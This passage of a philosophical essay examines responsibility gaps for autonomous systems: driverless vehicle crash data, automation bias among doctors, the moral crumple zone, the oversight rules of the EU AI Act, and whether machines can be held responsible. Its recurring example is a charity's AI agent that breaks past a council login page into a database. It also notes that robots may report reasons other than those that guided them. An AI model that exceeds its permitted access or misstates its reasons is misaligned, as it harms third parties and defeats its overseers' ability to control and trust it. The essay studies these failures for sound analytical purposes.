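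Such studies can help a government predict how juries and voters will react, and they show that scapegoating is a realistic worry. But they cannot settle who is responsible. The participants held a machine morally responsible for a massacre, which nearly all philosophers regard as a mistake, so they could also be wrong about the general. Kneer and Christen point out that attitudes may change as autonomous systems become common. People might learn to accept that no one is to blame for some harms, or they might go too far and stop blaming people who deserve it.

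### An answer for the victims

Instead of punishment, the dead man's family may want someone to tell them how the van came to run him over, why anyone thought it was fit to be on the road, and what will change. If a responsibility gap meant that nobody owed them these answers, that would be a serious objection to using the van.

But someone can be answerable for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it, at least if Kiener is right about the lorry driver. Even if he is wrong, a firm can commit in advance to answering for what its vans do. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses the bolder idea that people could take responsibility for such harm simply by declaring that they do. So this reason supports requiring someone to keep the records and face the family as a condition of using the van. A firm that refuses to do this wrongs the family and can rightly be blamed for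 that.

Some answers will be incomplete. The manufacturer can explain what it tested and why it judged the van safe, but perhaps not why the software mistook this man for a heap of leaves. A human driver who looked straight at a cyclist and did not see him usually cannot explain why either, and nobody proposes to ban human drivers for that reason.

The objection is stronger when a person is entitled to the reasons for a decision, not just an account of an accident. A prisoner refused parole on software's recommendation cannot learn why from a record of how its makers tested it. If nobody can give him the reasons, there is a good case for not using the software in parole decisions, however accurate it is on average.

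### Someone who bears the decision

Sparrow makes a more principled objection, that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin. He is writing about enemies in war, where he thinks fighting justly requires that someone be responsible. Königs considers whether the objection also applies to self-driving cars and work robots.

Königs thinks the argument from respect fails everywhere. He argues that if respect is about what we express, it matters little compared with a life, and we can express it in other ways, such as with monuments or a minute's silence. He thinks the best way to show respect for people's lives is to avoid killing them, which might require using the machine. Sparrow himself accepts that whether such a killing expresses disrespect depends on social convention, and Königs replies that we should change or ignore a convention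 that leads to more deaths.

This dismisses the objection too quickly, because it need not be about symbols. Someone might hold that before a person suffers serious harm, another person should have thought about them and judged the harm acceptable. A minute's silence afterwards does not replace that judgment. But in the van's case, people have met this requirement in the only way open to them. Nobody chose to kill the man at the corner, but the managers chose to expose everyone on the route to a small risk, and they can take responsibility for that decision just as a bus company's managers do. The objection is stronger when a system selects a particular person for harm, as when it decides which of two patients gets the last ventilator.

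Yet Danaher has since suggested handing choices like these over to machines. In a tragic choice, two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Following Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, he holds that whichever patient she saves, her obligation to the other remains. Williams compared such conflicts to conflicts of desire. If you spend the summer in Aruba, you may still wish you had gone to New York, whereas your belief that you married on a Friday disappears once you discover it was a Saturday.

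Danaher describes three ways to cope with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which is comfortable but dishonest. They can take responsibility for it, which is honest but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame. Or they can delegate it. Delegating to other people may only concentrate the burden, as it does for Facebook moderators, who look at disturbing posts all day so that other users do not have to. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine can be less burdensome because it feels no distress, provided that we accept the resulting responsibility gap and do not look for someone to carry the burden anyway.

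Danaher limits his claim to tragic choices and reliable machines, and he worries that people who delegate too much will lose the ability to make moral decisions. He also considers Ezio Di Nucci's objection that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even if making it would not have been. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field are not answerable for where the boundary falls. He also thinks people should not have to bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice even when they make it themselves.

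That last point weakens Danaher's case for machines. If the doctor chose conscientiously, she did not deserve blame, so the machine relieves her only of distress. A lottery would do the same and would be easier to explain to the families. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best but thinks machines can do better when there are many considerations to weigh.

Danaher also faces the objection that a programmer must specify how the machine trades one value against another, which makes the tragedy harder to ignore. He answers that designers can leave these trade-offs opaque. But then nobody could tell the unsuccessful patient's family how the machine had weighed his life, and a dishonest hospital could more easily present ordinary cost-cutting as a tragic choice. Danaher argues convincingly that it can be good if nobody is to blame for the outcome, but it does not follow that it would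 be good if nobody had to explain why the hospital used this machine and what the machine was designed to favour.

### The cost of holding back

None of the four reasons justifies a general ban by itself, but each may still matter, and scaling back has drawbacks of its own. The best evidence of those drawbacks comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes crash figures for its cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone (55 fewer).

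The comparison group is passenger vehicles in police-recorded crashes, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. On this basis, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.67.

Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. It does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and its cars were in only about three crashes of that severity, where human drivers would have had about 58, so it is hard to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars use only urban roads mapped beforehand. The average for human drivers also includes drunk and exhausted people, so a bakery that could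 hire a sober professional needs a different comparison.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results varied a good deal between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception.

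Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies' figures may differ partly because they count different crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, though both studies find a large one overall.

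The number of crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Harms for which no one is responsible could likewise become more common while the roads become safer.

The harms will also be easier to see than the benefits. In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people, assuming that each crash they avoided would have hurt at least one person. Nobody can identify those people, but when a driverless car injures someone, the victim is known and has a family who want to know whose fault it was.

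### How much worse is an unassignable death?

Nobody publishes the number of crashes for which no one is responsible, so an invented case will have to do. Suppose that human drivers in some country cause 100 deaths a year and that a driverless system doing the same work would cause 60. Someone is responsible for 40 of those 60 deaths, and the other 20 are unassignable. Let *w* be the number of ordinary deaths that one unassignable death counts for. On these figures, a ban is justified only if

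40 + 20*w* > 100,

which means that *w* must be greater than 3. The system saves 40 lives, or two for every unassignable death, so each unassignable death would have to be more than three times as bad as an ordinary one.

It is hard to see why a death would be so much worse because no one can be blamed for it. The victim loses the same either way. If the country has a million people, all equally exposed, the system reduces each person's yearly risk of death from 100 in a million to 60 in a million. People who preferred the ban for their own sake would accept a higher chance of being killed in return for a better chance that someone would be to blame for it. The families' frustration, the scapegoating and the loss of trust in the courts are real harms, but to justify the ban, the harms from these 20 cases would together have to be worse than 40 deaths.

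The example also favours the ban by assuming that someone is responsible for every death that human drivers cause. Some of those drivers will not be at fault, like Williams's lorry driver. If 10 of the 100 deaths are unassignable too, *w* must be greater than 5. If 20 or more are, no value of *w* can justify the ban, because the ban would lead to more deaths without making fewer of them unassignable. A defender of the ban may reply that the lorry driver can at least answer for the death, but the people who built and deployed the system can answer for the deaths it causes in the same way.

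Other people regard responsibility as an absolute condition, so that no number of lives saved can make up for its absence. They must accept the ban in this example, even if the system caused only one death a year for which no one could be held responsible and human drivers caused 100. They can point out that many of us accept absolute limits elsewhere. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the patient's organs. But the surgeon would be using the patient as a means, while the driverless system uses nobody. It exposes the public to a risk, as human drivers do, but the risk is smaller.

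The absolute view also has trouble with small probabilities. Any complicated machine might one day kill someone in a way that nobody could have foreseen. A rule against every such risk would forbid most of engineering and medicine. If the rule allows small enough risks, its defenders have to decide how small, and it is difficult to do that without weighing the risk against the machine's benefits, which the absolute view rejects.

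People who weigh the harms must also accept awkward conclusions. If they set *w* at 1, they must prefer a system that causes 99 deaths a year, all unassignable, to human drivers who cause 100. If they set it at 4, they must keep the human drivers even when the system would cause only 60 deaths, and let 40 more people die each year so that there is someone to hold responsible. They have no agreed method for choosing between these values, and firms that sell the system will argue for a low one. Some of the 60 people killed by the system would also have lived under the ban, and the lower total may not console their families.

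Even so, weighing seems the better approach. It can include everything that is bad about an unassignable death, whereas the absolute view leaves out the people who die because of the ban. It also allows for arrangements between full use and a ban. Suppose that keeping a person in charge of each vehicle would result in 70 deaths a year, only 5 of them unassignable. The total would be 65 + 5*w*, against 40 + 20*w* for the system on its own. If an unassignable death is twice as bad as an ordinary one, the totals are 75 with the person and 80 without, so it is better to keep the person even though 10 more people die. But this holds only if the person has enough control and knowledge to be responsible for the other 65 deaths, and is not merely someone to blame.

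## Does human oversight restore responsibility?

The person in charge of an autonomous system is meant to catch some of its mistakes and be responsible for the rest. Either can happen without the other. A bored supervisor who signs whatever the machine produces prevents nothing, though the signature makes it look as if somebody made a decision. A good supervisor may prevent half of the accidents and still have had no chance of preventing the rest.

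### What an overseer needs

Besides approving each action (in the loop) or watching and stepping in (on the loop), people can review what the system did afterwards.

If the housing charity had put its researcher in the loop, she would have had to approve several thousand steps that Friday evening, including the command that got past the council's login page. On the loop, she would have watched the same steps scroll up her screen, with a button to stop them. If she had only read the log on Monday, strangers would already have downloaded the records. Review afterwards works better for decisions that someone can still reverse, such as the refusal of a loan.

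None of these roles would by itself have made her responsible for the break-in. She would also have needed information about what each command would do and enough time to think about it, which she would not have had if a new command came every two seconds. She would have needed the skill to recognise an attack on a database, which housing researchers don't usually learn. A stop button would not have given her real authority if her director complained about every interruption. She would also have needed a realistic chance of noticing one bad step among thousands of harmless ones.

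These requirements apply the control and knowledge conditions to a supervisor. Time and authority give her control, and information and skill give her knowledge. She may have all four and still miss an error, because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens.

Overseers often lack these things for a reason that is hard to remove. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that organisations use AI because a person would take too long to understand the situation fully. They then ask a person to decide without that understanding.

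If the researcher could not have done the job properly, someone else may be responsible for giving it to her. A director who asks one employee to approve 5,000 commands in an evening should know that she will not read them. But the director may have relied on the developer's assurance that user approval was an adequate safeguard, and then we have to ask what the developer knew about how users behave.

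### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners were calling for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an account that also covers civilian machines. They began with a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outdoors even to rescue someone is not responding to reasons in the right way. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but their way of deciding is not their own.

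Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people decide and act, and they adapt both requirements to it. Their tracking condition says that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also respond correctly when the facts are different, so good results so far are not enough. In one of their examples, a program seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The bakery's van likewise passed its corner safely for weeks while only leaves lay there, but throughout that time it would not have braked for a person.

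A manufacturer can meet the tracking condition by improving the system or by simplifying its surroundings. If a vehicle cannot cope with cyclists, a city could give it a separate lane. How reliable the system must be depends on what it is for, but the condition does not require perfection.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

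It matters that one person meets both parts. Suppose the van's engineers know that it has trouble with people who are kneeling, but assume that the bakery will answer for any accident. The bakery's manager accepts that she will have to answer, but believes the van can recognise anyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case with this structure and conclude that there is a responsibility gap. People could easily have closed this gap by training the manager or by making the engineers responsible for telling her, so it looks more like a failure of organisation than like the gap Matthias described.

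On this account, a person in the loop may have no meaningful control, for example if their job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. People may also control a system without approving each action, provided they understand it and restrict its use beforehand. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from collisions in a split second, and a pilot may have no time to judge whether to override one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the pilot has an earlier duty to check that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. Designers must make this check possible, and responsibility may trace back to them if the pilot did his part and the system still failed.

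The account is less clear about whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, because the weapon responds to her bad reasons. This seems right if the aim is to find someone to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the account to AI agents, discusses the opposing view that a system must respond to good reasons, not just to whatever moves its user. It also notes that a system may track people's immediate reasons perfectly but not their more distant ones. The charity's agent tracked the researcher's wish for more data very well, but it didn't track her wish to stay within the law, which she never thought to type.

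Neither condition helps much with a failure that nobody could have anticipated. If no engineer, manager or user could have known that the van might mistake a kneeling man for leaves, nobody fully understood the van's possible effects. Adding a supervisor would help only if the supervisor could recognise the mistake in time to brake.

### Do overseers notice mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists also saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. This rating was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave them reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

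Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions instead of using a real AI system. A product in use would presumably be wrong less often than the experiment's 12 times in 40, but its users would then have less reason to doubt it.

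Experience may offer more protection in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI system that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers judged the scans with false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, the study is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, and hospitals do not have enough experts to check everything.

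Telling doctors about the problem does not seem to solve it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower, even though its members were free to ignore the AI.

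Citations can make people more likely to accept AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. This figure was 92% when the model's advice had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, citations raised the rate at which physicians adopted the advice from 34% to 77%. Developers include citations partly so that people can check the advice, but these physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to believe it.

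An overseer on the loop must instead notice when a system starts to go wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), 48 physicians worked with a diagnostic AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Afterwards, only six reported noticing the decline, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Their average trust in it fell slightly. The half who gave their own assessments before seeing the AI's also became less confident in those assessments, although the assessments did not get worse. Some may have sensed that something was wrong and blamed themselves.

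Feedback does not reliably correct the AI's influence either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as either highly or weakly sensitive to a medicine. The physicians struggled to learn that all the patients were equally sensitive, even though they could tell from the results.

These experiments are limited because no patient was at risk, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual, and because the researchers chose errors that suited their purpose. But the results agree well enough to make it difficult to blame the overseer. We usually judge whether people took reasonable care by comparing them with competent people in the same position. If four in five inexperienced radiologists go wrong after a wrong suggestion, it is hard to say that any one of them fell below that standard. A hospital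 that knows these figures and still uses an inexperienced radiologist as its only safeguard is easier to blame.

Oversight may also weaken the skills it depends on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using AI regularly for other colonoscopies. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

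A later trial in Norway did not find this loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and were at 36.3% after they stopped, but there was no significant change from the first phase to the last after adjusting for differences between patients. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss. Loss of skill is not yet an established effect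 of using AI, but hospitals should measure it because it remains a risk.

### When review adds mistakes

Even a reviewer who catches many errors may leave a system worse than before. Suppose that a hospital's AI reads 10,000 scans and gets 200 of them wrong. A doctor reviews every scan and catches 40% of the errors, which removes 80 and leaves 120. But she also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct readings, which adds 98 new errors. The total is now

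120 + 98 = 218.

At three minutes a scan, the doctor spends 500 hours on the review, and the hospital makes 18 more errors than it would have without her, although it now has a doctor's signature on each one.

In general, if the AI makes *E* errors in *N* cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs, review reduces the number of errors only if

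*cE* > *f*(*N* − *E*).

With 200 errors and *f* at 1%, the doctor would have to catch more than 49% of the errors to prevent more than she causes. If the AI improved and made only 100 errors, she would have to catch more than 99% of them. A doctor who reduces errors with a poor system can therefore add to them when the hospital buys a better one.

| Errors by the AI alone, in 10,000 scans | Errors the doctor catches | Correct readings she overturns | Errors left |
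|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 690 |
| 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

The numbers are invented, but experiments show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

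Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. In one set of experiments they describe, an AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. With hotel reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output or its confidence level made no significant difference across the experiments as a whole.

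Some errors matter more than others, so counting them is not the only way to judge a reviewer. If the 80 errors the doctor caught were missed cancers, and the 98 she added were false alarms that led to a second scan, the patients are much better off with her. A hospital that keeps her should still know which kinds of error she prevents.

Her signature also means different things for different errors. She introduced 98 through her own decisions, some of which may have been reasonable. The other 120 were the AI's, and she approved them. She catches only 40% of the AI's errors, and her colleagues may do no better, so it would be unfair to blame her for each one she missed.

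She also has little reason to overrule the AI more often. She overturned 178 of its readings, and only 80 of those decisions were right. If the hospital tells her that she was wrong in more than half of these cases, she will sensibly disagree with the AI less often. The hospital could avoid this by sending her only the scans on which the AI is least reliable, if it knows which those are.

### The moral crumple zone

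In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, people often assign responsibility to someone who, like the doctor, had little control over what an automated system did. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

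One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but long flights on autopilot had given them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just when flying became difficult.

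A death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what may happen to a human overseer. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was on the loop, since her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking for when Uber's software was driving.

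Vasquez had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had previously sent two employees in each car, but by then it sent only one. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

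Vasquez bears some blame. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She could see the road, and she had the authority and skill to brake. Her case therefore differs from that of a doctor who looks carefully at a scan and still misses the error.

But Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly. She had to sit alone for hours, watching a car drive itself round the same streets in case something happened. Uber could foresee that some of its drivers would stop paying attention, even if it could not foresee which ones or when. The same kind of knowledge of risk makes a developer answerable for releasing an agent. It seems unfair that the criminal law punished only her failure.

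A firm may be tempted to keep a supervisor who takes the blame for accidents, even when it knows the supervisor prevents very few of them, because the supervisor's wages cost less than redesigning the system. The gap in responsibility then seems to disappear, though no one has more control over the machine.

A test can distinguish a real overseer from someone who is only there to take the blame. Before any accident, the firm should be able to say which errors it expects the overseer to catch and how often people in that position have caught them in trials. If it cannot, responsibility for the errors that get through should fall on the people who decided to depend on the overseer, not on the overseer.

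### Rules that require oversight

Many governments require people to oversee important AI systems. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers (roughly, the developers) of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. How much is necessary depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

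Under the Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people from their faces or other physical features at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law may waive this for police, migration and border authorities. Article 26, also in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

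On paper, these provisions cover most of what an overseer needs. They do not mention time, though a court could perhaps count time as support. Neither article makes the overseer responsible for errors that get through. The articles also leave out many systems. The Act leaves vehicles like the bakery's van to separate safety legislation, and a general-purpose agent that collects rents for a charity is probably not high-risk.

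Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, for the reasons the experiments on automation bias suggest. Green concludes that the policies give a false sense of security. They make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and they let the agencies and vendors who chose an algorithm shift responsibility to the staff who use it.

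Green proposes that institutions carry the burden instead. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify doing so and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Before relying on its doctor, the hospital would have to find out that she leaves 218 errors, and the managers who approved the arrangement would have to defend that number.

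Defenders of oversight rules make their best case when they accept much of this. If a society is not ready to let a machine decide alone, a person with a machine may be the best choice available, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. A person can also do things that a count of errors does not measure. A prisoner can tell a parole officer that someone has confused him with his brother in the file. A software system may have no way to use that information, but an officer with the authority to overrule it can check, and can explain the decision to him afterwards.

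Oversight rules also affect design. A system that nobody can stop or interpret fails Article 14 even if it is usually right, so regulators have a reason to keep some systems off the market. If regulators read the word "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers catch the errors they are there to catch, Article 14 would go further and come close to what Green wants. But if they accept a stop button and a training course as enough, his criticism applies in full, since the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

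The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the European Union's AI Act, postponed Article 14, on human oversight, without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Models already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) examines how well oversight will work as AI becomes more capable, and how it could deteriorate. Evidence that people can oversee one model may not apply to a more capable successor, so a deployer that switches models would need to test its overseers again.

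## Can the machine, or someone not at fault, be made responsible?

When neither the makers nor the overseers of a system deserve blame for a harm, the remaining way out of the dilemma is to change the norms so that someone is responsible anyway. If these are moral norms, people would have to agree that it is fair to hold responsible someone they would now excuse. Tigard proposes holding the machine itself responsible. Other philosophers have looked for a person who did nothing wrong but is willing, or has a duty, to take responsibility.

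### Holding machines responsible

Tigard starts from a dispute about why people are responsible. On the property view, we hold people responsible because they already are. On the process view, which Strawson held, people are responsible because we hold them responsible. If the property view is right, we have to look for the features of a responsible agent in the bakery's van, and we won't find them. If the process view is right, we can ask instead whether it would be worth extending the practice of holding people responsible to vans.

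Tigard's proposal relies on the process view, though he does not commit to either view in its pure form. He accepts that on what he calls the natural picture of moral agency, only fully functioning adult humans are moral agents, but he thinks our attitudes and practices can still adapt to AI systems.

Responsibility comes in several kinds, and a machine might bear one without the others. In 1996, the American philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. Suppose a man drives fast past a school because he despises the parents who wait outside it. His contempt is attributable to him, because the driving expresses what he values. He is also accountable, because the parents may demand that he slow down and a court may take away his licence. Shoemaker adds a third kind, answerability, which the man has for the judgment behind his driving.

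It is hard to say what attitude the charity's agent expressed toward the tenants when it broke into the council's database. If asked for its reasons, the agent will supply some, but they may not be the ones that guided it. Champagne's *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* points out that a robot can act on one set of principles and report another, because engineers can improve its explanations separately from its performance.

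Accountability looks more promising for machines, because people can sanction a harmful machine by restricting, correcting or retraining it, without settling what goes on inside it. Tigard justifies these sanctions by their results and does not claim that the machine deserves them. He also hopes that treating some AI systems as if they were moral subjects might help us keep up our concern for one another, much as a child who never kicks a robot dog may be less likely to kick a real one.

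### The false spy

Champagne objects that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials arrest as a spy. They ask him where a secret briefcase is, and he truthfully says he does not know, but a spy would say the same. State television broadcasts the story, and more than a billion people blame him, but he still knows nothing about the briefcase. Champagne thinks a robot is in the same position, because it lacks the mental states that would make it blameworthy, however many people treat it as if it had them.

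The example refutes only a crude process view, as does the worry about blaming small children. A practice of holding people responsible includes rules about excuses, and the tourist is innocent under those rules even if everyone has misapplied them. Similarly, a billion people can be wrong about who won an election, even though winning one is a status that exists only because of electoral rules.

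Champagne tells a true story with the same purpose. A woman in Quebec worked as a hospital nurse for 20 years before officials found that she had no nursing degree. Nobody could show that she had been incompetent, yet people cared very much that she was not a real nurse. But part of being a real nurse is having qualifications that a professional body recognises, so the story supports Tigard's view at least as well as his critic's.

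Replying in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) explains that he presented the two views as extremes only to make the contrast clear, and that most theorists probably hold something in between. He also seizes on Champagne's remark that once a jury has found someone guilty, that person is guilty, which sounds like the process view. This is a little unfair, since Champagne adds that the person "thus was" guilty, and seems to mean that a good jury discovers guilt that was already there.

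Tigard concedes that AI systems are too unlike people to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. He locates moral responsibility mainly in the human community, which now includes artificial agents. Champagne agrees that there can be reasons to treat some machines as if they were moral agents, and asks only how far we should go. He pictures maximum-security prisons where robot guards watch robot inmates that display boredom or remorse. So neither believes that the van deserves blame as a reckless driver would.

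### Why present machines are not moral agents

Part of Champagne's case rests on a preference for beings made of flesh. He notes that *Star Trek* devoted a whole episode to whether the android Data could deserve blame, while viewers took for granted that an alien could. That preference may be just prejudice. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, gives a better reason to deny that present machines can be responsible, because her test requires neither flesh nor consciousness.

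She thinks that most states and companies are moral agents in their own right. Such an organisation has an identity that is more than its members' identities combined and lasts over time, and it sees itself as a unit. It also has procedures for making decisions, reflecting on its reasons and acting. A company cannot feel remorse, but it can hold an inquiry into a death, conclude that its testing policy was wrong and adopt a better one.

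Erskine says a machine would need "reflexive autonomy" to be responsible, meaning the ability to evaluate and revise the instructions that guide it and to act for its own reasons. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that finds, tracks and destroys targets without human intervention, only reacts to what its radar detects.

The charity's agent can do more than that. When it met a locked page, it changed its plan and wrote new code. But the aim of collecting rents came from the researcher, and its readiness to break in came from how its developer built and trained it. People do not choose their upbringing either, but an adult can reject the values they grew up with and live differently. It is hard to tell whether an AI system could do the same, because a developer can train it to talk as though it had. Erskine takes no position on whether any machine ever will.

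The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is more optimistic about future machines. It argues that a robot that follows fixed rules will not function well among people, because human behaviour is creative and hard to predict. A successful robot must use information about the world to pursue its goals, and would therefore be capable of choice and intentional action. By that standard, the charity's agent may have chosen to enter the database. To meet Erskine's test, it must also have been able to understand a moral objection to doing so and act on it.

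Erskine is more worried about people who treat machines as moral agents too soon. An engineer built a many-legged robot that cleared mines by treading on them, losing a leg each time. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test because he thought it inhumane. If people pity so simple a machine, they may also be quick to let one take the blame. Erskine cites the engineer Mary Cummings, who warns that automation can act as a "moral buffer" between people and their own actions. This is a problem for Tigard, who justifies sanctions on machines by their results, because one result could be that developers feel less responsible.

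### If punishment only means repair

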